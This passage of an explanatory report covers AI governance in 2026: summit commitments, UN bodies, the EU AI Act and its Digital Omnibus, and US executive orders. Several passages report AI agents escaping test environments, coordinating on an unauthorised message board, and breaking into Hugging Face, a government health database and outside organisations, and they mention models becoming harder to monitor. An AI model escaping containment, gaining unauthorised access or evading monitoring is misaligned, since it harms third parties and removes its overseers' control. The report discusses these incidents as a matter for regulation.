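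None of the promises has a deadline. Stanciuc notes that there are no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power. Scott adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. The only mention of checking compliance is in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the commitments don't include how it would work. The Canadian copy omits the word from that list, perhaps because it is an earlier draft.

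The missing signatories are the bigger weakness. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, nor did any Chinese company, even though Zhipu.ai had accepted the Seoul commitments.

The United States did not sign the Paris Call despite his presence, which complicates the view that Washington will accept anything non-binding. The Call is as voluntary as the New Delhi declaration. In June the United States had also signed a joint statement with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. It supported the texts about growth and adoption but not the one about dangerous capabilities, so it probably objects to the subject as well as to binding rules. Or it may simply not have wanted to join a French initiative.

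Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### Do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

The lack of a binding agreement would matter less if companies reliably kept voluntary promises. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from eight commitments that AI companies began making to the Biden White House in 2023, such as security testing before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments with a detailed rubric, using what each had publicly disclosed.

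The average company scored a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, which is troubling because anyone who steals the weights gets a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The method probably understates what companies do, because a firm that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. But the rubric also gives credit for disclosures that nobody outside the company has checked, which could push scores too high. A good score also doesn't show that the promise caused the conduct, since some of these companies would have tested their models anyway.

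The Seoul commitments are harder to score because each company wrote its own thresholds. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that later signed the Paris Call, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

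Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Both gaps concern central parts of what they had accepted at Seoul. However, the Seoul text did not require the demanding aviation and nuclear power standards used in the comparison, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke its promise. The study also covers only what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

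Companies' own accounts are more favourable. OpenAI says it published its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles dangerous capabilities, following the Bletchley summit. The timing fits, but doesn't show whether OpenAI would have written the framework without the summit.

The evidence suggests that summit commitments are fairly good at getting companies to publish documents such as safety frameworks. There is much less evidence that they have led a company to do something more demanding, such as delaying a model or giving outsiders access they could not otherwise get. Most of the developers that agreed to pre-release testing at Bletchley were slow to allow it.

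## What has the United Nations been able to do?

The United Nations has a fixed membership of 193 states, whereas the AI summits' participants change and their texts commit governments to little. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Neither body can make rules, unlike the UN Security Council, which took up frontier AI in September 2026. The United States and China disagreed there about whether AI should be governed globally at all.

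### The panel and the Dialogue

A single resolution created the panel and the Dialogue, both of which the 2024 Global Digital Compact had promised. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the resolution gave the panel 40 experts and asked the Dialogue to build consensus, with the aims of strengthening AI governance, supporting the UN's development goals and closing digital divides.

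The experts serve in a personal capacity from February 2026 to February 2029 and report every year, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, according to Tanner and colleagues. Unless the Assembly renews that mandate, the panel will still be writing reports after the forum meant to discuss them has closed.

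Neither body can bind a government, because the Assembly itself has no such power. The Assembly could have told the Dialogue to draft a treaty for states to ratify, but it asked only for discussion. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that states can next review them in 2027 or 2028, and might then "potentially give it more teeth".

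This modest mandate made the resolution easy to accept, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, said the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN is still relevant. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, supported the text. But the delegate warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its priorities, above all help with building AI capacity and a real role in AI talks.

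The United States let the resolution through. It was willing to object alone, since at the same meeting it called for a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

### The vote on the panel's members

Six months later the US did object. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, AP (2026) reported. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 member states did not take part, so the vote does not show universal support.

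Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not give international bodies authority over AI because authoritarian governments might sway them. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

The objection about authority is hard to apply to a panel that only writes reports. The complaint about selection is stronger. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the members were chosen from over 2,600 candidates after an independent review, but all three reviewers were part of the UN system: its telecommunications agency (the ITU), its office for digital technologies, and UNESCO. The panel does not look tilted towards China, which has two members, the same number as the United States. Ukraine abstained because of one member, the Russian AI regulation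 expert Andrei Neznamov.

In the same Assembly session, the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it too. The US delegation said the text risked leading towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

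### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and lasted two days. Every member state could take part, but Stokel-Walker counts delegations from 163 countries, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Separate sessions covered the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

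Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global governance system. He warned against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future. Vibe-coding means telling an AI roughly what software to write and trusting the result. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons and proposed a pledge on child safety. The EU sent one of the European Commission's most senior technology officials, Roberto Viola, who warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

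Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting later that month where policy specialists discussed the results. Several of them saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see where it would lead. Both views can be right, because governments with no AI developers were heard in Geneva but had no negotiation to join.

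While preparing the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months on what it should cover. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The consultation recorded only the views of those who chose to answer it, so the ranking is not a poll of world opinion. But it matches what the Group of 77 said when the Assembly created the Dialogue. The reason is that most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, and the UN can help them train officials or get access to computing power much sooner than it can help them slow down an AI laboratory in California.

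The ranking also suggests that American opposition is not the only thing keeping the UN from making safety rules. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members consider capacity-building more pressing. If the United States dropped its objections, the first result might well be a fund for capacity-building rather than a limit on frontier models.

Companies have a separate UN forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch days before the Dialogue. It brings together heads of state and executives from firms such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Its first priority is also access, for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

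### The panel's first report

The panel presented its preliminary report at the Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The experts covered seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety. They found that the amount of software work AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. They also documented links between severe harm to mental health and chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

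The panel said policymakers face a dilemma because they need scientific evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The UN's own timetable illustrates this, as almost two years passed between the promise of a panel in September 2024 and its first report. At the rate the panel gives, the capacity of AI agents would have doubled at least three times in that period.

The panel can move faster on narrower subjects. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel had published a brief on the incident by the time world leaders met in New York in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

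The co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the report because they argued that these would politicise the panel's work on evidence. This is a reasonable way to protect a new body that the world's leading AI power voted against, and the UN's climate panel avoids prescribing policy for similar reasons. But it leaves a gap, because the panel does not propose measures, the Dialogue does not negotiate them, and the Assembly gave neither job to another body.

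Bengio has been less restrained when speaking for himself. In September, he told the Security Council that frontier AI needed licensing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He may have been giving a personal view, but a government that distrusts the panel is unlikely to treat that view as separate from his role as co-chair.

Some academics also doubt the panel's independence. The day after the Dialogue ended, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not show that the panel is independent. It helps that members serve as individuals and not as national delegates, but politics played a part both when the secretary-general assembled the list and when governments voted on it.

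Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which is another reason for caution. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw growing agreement on AI risks across international forums and attributed it partly to these two reports. Some of that agreement may reflect Bengio's influence on both.

### The Security Council

AI had become a routine subject at the UN by September 2026. In that month's General Debate, where leaders address the Assembly, it came up in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five in 2022. France, which held the rotating presidency of the Security Council, called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. On the same day, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, Australia's prime minister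 revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

Unlike the Assembly, the Council can make decisions that the UN Charter requires every member state to carry out. In 2004 it used that power to require all states to outlaw helping terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. France raised a similar concern in its case for discussing AI there, arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a decision, so the Council could regulate AI only if none of them objected.

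France had arranged a briefing, at which members listen to speakers and state their positions but do not negotiate. The speakers included Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company the agents had attacked. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Amodei told the Council that "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

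According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, all four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents. Bengio proposed a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism, Altman wanted a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and Amodei wanted states to notify one another of incidents that affect global security. Delangue went furthest on disclosure, suggesting that companies should have to share the full records of what their agents did.

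They differed on what else to do. Altman and Amodei both wanted common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems that let states check whether others were keeping their commitments. Bengio wanted agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Delangue worried more about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful AI, and recommended wider use of open-source tools.

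Friederike Schüür, a policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, had told Stokel-Walker two days earlier that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, and that monitoring AI incidents was one area where international action might be achievable. That looks right, because governments could share reports of past incidents without first agreeing on how dangerous future systems will be or which models to restrict. Sharing reports would still fall far short of limiting AI development.

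Two of the best-known American AI executives asked for common international standards at the meeting, but their own government's position left little room for such standards. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

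Kratsios did not reject dialogue itself, so Washington might accept an exchange of incident reports with no central authority. Oweke was not optimistic about going further. He told Stokel-Walker that AI companies had often urged governments to act together but had not participated meaningfully when the UN discussed AI. He also said that convincing the US government to value the UN would be "an extremely uphill task".

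### Guterres's deadline and the Russian draft

On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). As secretary-general, he cannot oblige states to negotiate one. The second Dialogue, in May 2027, falls within that year, but its mandate is for discussion. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the proposal.

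A vote in the same week showed how hard that could be. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft endorses the UN as a meeting place for talks on civilian uses of AI in development and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reports that the draft calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

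Kommersant reports 42 abstentions and EconoTimes reports 47. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a separate vote on trade at the same meeting, so it may have repeated that figure by mistake, and 42 seems more likely.

The United States and the EU's 27 members almost certainly voted against. EconoTimes reports their objections and then says that Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway "also" voted no, and the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov complained that Western states had voted against. The total of 57 opposing votes would also be hard to reach without the EU.

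Few critics attacked the idea of a UN role. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus, and the United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

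Chumakov dismissed such arguments as tricks to delay important decisions. He said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from a few countries and corporations. Distrust of the sponsor probably played a part, but Western governments also had reason to worry that a procedural text could determine who later writes a treaty. In 2019 the Assembly passed a Russian resolution that many of them opposed, and that resolution began the negotiations that produced the UN's cybercrime convention in 2024.

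### Who wants UN rules, and of what kind

| Date | Subject of the vote | Result | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Creating the panel and the Dialogue | Consensus | None |
| 2025–26 session | Military AI | Five votes against | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi |
| February 2026 | The panel's members | 117 to 2 | United States, Paraguay |
| November 2026 (committee) | Russian draft on civilian AI | 79 to 57 | Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland and, almost certainly, the United States and EU states |

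None of these texts would have put a binding limit on a frontier model, so the votes show how many states support UN involvement in AI, which is far more than have shown support for UN rules. Opposing votes rose from 2 in February to 57 in November, but many of the states that voted no in November had backed the panel. They were rejecting a particular sponsor's attempt to shape what came next, rather than turning against the UN.

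EU governments want the UN to provide independent evidence and a forum that includes companies and civil society. Their delegate welcomed the panel's co-chairs in June (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026). Russia wants the UN to have a role in civilian AI but voted against the resolution on military AI, where its armed forces would have more at stake. China supported the panel and is calling for global governance, while also building its own AI organisation.

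Many developing countries want a share in the technology and a say in its rules. In the November debate, Cuba's delegate asked for a meaningful role in both. Mexico voted for the draft but insisted on respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

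## What does the EU AI Act require, and how much of it applies?

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is binding in all 27 member states. Among other things, it turns some of the promises companies made at Seoul into legal duties, such as assessing and reducing the severe risks of their most capable models. Those duties applied by December 2026, as did the Act's bans and transparency rules. The detailed rules for high-risk systems did not, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, days before many were due to start.

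### Bans, high-risk systems and transparency

For most AI systems, the Act's requirements depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses outright. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

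High-risk systems are legal but subject to many requirements. Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, and the law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Others count because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the software, the company will have to assess its own compliance and register the system in an EU database. (Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.) After that, it will have to monitor how the software performs. Breaking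 these rules could cost it up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Some organisations will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

The transparency rules are much lighter. Chatbot providers must make sure users are told that they are not talking to a human, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. AI-generated content also needs machine-readable marks so that software can detect it. The Act imposes almost no duties on ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

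### The rules for general-purpose models

Sorting AI by its use works badly for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, because thousands of other companies may build it into products its developer has never seen. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

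Stricter rules cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes this risk when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion). A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

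Unlike Bletchley's relative definition of frontier models, this threshold is a fixed number. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so they can know in advance that the rules will cover their model. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from fewer operations, so a fixed number goes out of date.

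Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce its systemic risks.
- They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Paris and New Delhi declarations left out much the same dangers. Providers must also tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced, according to its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

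The Act does not limit how capable a model may become, and a company does not need a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. The company makes the first judgment about whether the risks are acceptable, but unlike under the Seoul commitments, a regulator can challenge that judgment.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for models are broad, so it can be unclear how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk.

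Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2025 Meta publicly refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission says most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed.

Signing a code of practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. A code gives providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find the result inadequate.

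### Who enforces the Act, and against whom

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

The Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers for breaking the main rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Patrick Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also test a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Before giving such an order, it normally holds a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments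 that the Commission then makes binding.

The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they place AI on the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' output. Foreign providers of general-purpose models generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. An American developer therefore cannot avoid the Act by having no European office, though it could avoid most of it by keeping a model out of the EU. Large developers have a strong reason not to, since they would lose a market of about 450 million people.

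### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity law. Parliament and the member states separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that it could take effect before the 2 August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

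Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #34*, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed to start them once the necessary technical standards were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

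The law also bans "nudifier" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, after sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

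The ban applies to providers of apps sold for this purpose. It also applies to providers of general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them. A person or business using a system breaks the ban only if they make the banned material with it. Existing products are not exempt.

The AI Office also now supervises AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model or by another company in the same corporate group, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement and border control. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's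 average daily income or turnover.

The table shows what applied in early December 2026.

| Rules | Start date | Do they apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, and the duty to support staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, for models released since then |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
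| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
| Bans on nudifiers and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet |
| High-risk systems, by use | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Not yet |
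| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Not yet |

The date for older models comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Simplification or deregulation?

The amending law gives two reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk requirements, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise them. According to the law, starting on time would have raised companies' costs without a good reason.

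Supporters also argued that Europe was falling behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That September, Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president who had written a report on EU competitiveness, called for a pause in the next stage of high-risk rules.

Critics saw the changes as deregulation. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations called the wider digital package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Opponents blamed lobbying by technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration, which was threatening trade measures over EU digital rules.

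The missing standards justify some delay. Without them, the company selling software to rank job applicants would have had to guess what counted as accurate or unbiased enough, and a wrong guess could have been very expensive. But the member states caused part of the problem by setting up their authorities late, and job applicants now have to wait 16 months longer for the protection.

Some applicants will wait even longer, because a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later deadline gives companies more time to qualify for it. Software changes often, which should limit the harm, though the exemption could give companies a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended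 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The delay in standards also cannot justify the permanent changes. The Omnibus takes AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, which Freshfields describes as among the most contested points in the negotiations. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028, so the effect will depend on how strict those are. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, and companies now have to "support" their staff's knowledge of AI instead of ensuring that it is sufficient. These changes reduce what the Act requires, although the last one is minor.

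The Commission proposed letting companies skip registration in the EU database if they judged their own systems not to be high-risk. Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this, preserving a way for outsiders to find out that a company has made such a judgment. Lawmakers also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

The claim about American pressure is harder to support from the text of the Omnibus. The rules for general-purpose models affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most directly, and the Omnibus left those rules on schedule while strengthening the AI Office. The change for machinery mostly helps manufacturers, many of them European. Washington may have influenced the timing or the general mood, and American companies also benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules, but the demands of European industry better explain the content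 of the law.

It is therefore fair to call parts of the Omnibus deregulation, but not the whole, because the EU's rules on severe risks from the most advanced models were at least as strong after July 2026 as before.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An earlier Agence Europe report, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, put the number working on AI safety at 40. Both figures are small for an office that has to check the work of the world's largest AI companies.

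A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary on the Paris summit.

The Commission had said that little would change in August. It described "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a company discuss the company's safety practices, as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. This approach makes sense for a small office that needs the companies' technical knowledge, but the conversations are private, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how demanding the office is.

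The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security.

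More than 30 providers got requests, according to Cornelißen. Some questions were about safety and security, and others were about copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the office.

By then the office had more urgent incidents to deal with. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act requires prompt reporting, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks.

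On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Meanwhile, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing advanced models from both companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

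In November the Commission asked for more details, such as how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine would take longer, because the procedure gives a company access to the Commission's file and the chance to answer preliminary findings in writing (summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

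Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use every available power, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office can demand better evidence, but it needs enough experts to recognise when an answer is incomplete.

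The Act also exempts research. Lawyers told Euronews that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents, because both companies' models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the break-ins could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable case. It holds that providers must notify it of advanced models still in development, which implies that the Act can apply before release. A test that reaches outside computers also harms people who never agreed to take part. But a duty to notify the regulator is much narrower than a duty to run every experiment safely, and a court might read the exemption literally. The EU could then regulate a model once it was on sale but would have little power over the kind of testing in which these break-ins happened.

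## How does the United States govern AI without a comprehensive law?

No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models in the United States. The federal government relies on executive orders, voluntary arrangements with developers, and older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department apparently used one of those laws to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both worldwide in response. The only binding American rules written for frontier developers come from the states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois.

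### From Biden's order to the campaign against state laws

Biden's 2023 executive order created a reporting duty, described in Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Because the duty rested on an executive order, Trump was able to revoke it on his own in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to remove any remaining parts of Biden's policy that hindered the industry.

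The US government and some AI companies continued to cooperate on testing. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. After the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, both companies said they were still working with it. The agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot stop a release.

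Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as calling for "examining and removing onerous regulations". The plan also assigned the testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so the administration kept some interest in dangerous capabilities. In the same month, Trump barred federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", which put pressure on developers through government purchasing.

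By the end of 2025, the administration's main target was state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), presents these laws as an obstacle to American leadership. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers onerous and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them.

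The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because federal preemption of state law normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The Senate had already rejected such an act in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### Executive Order 14409

In spring 2026, new AI models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, proved very good at finding security flaws in software. The White House drafted an order in response, but Trump postponed it in May, hours before the signing ceremony. He said it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). An outline of the draft asked developers for 90 days of access before public release, Defense One (2026) reported, and industry had complained of overregulation. Compliance would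 have been voluntary, at least on paper, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its procedure for frontier models works like this:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
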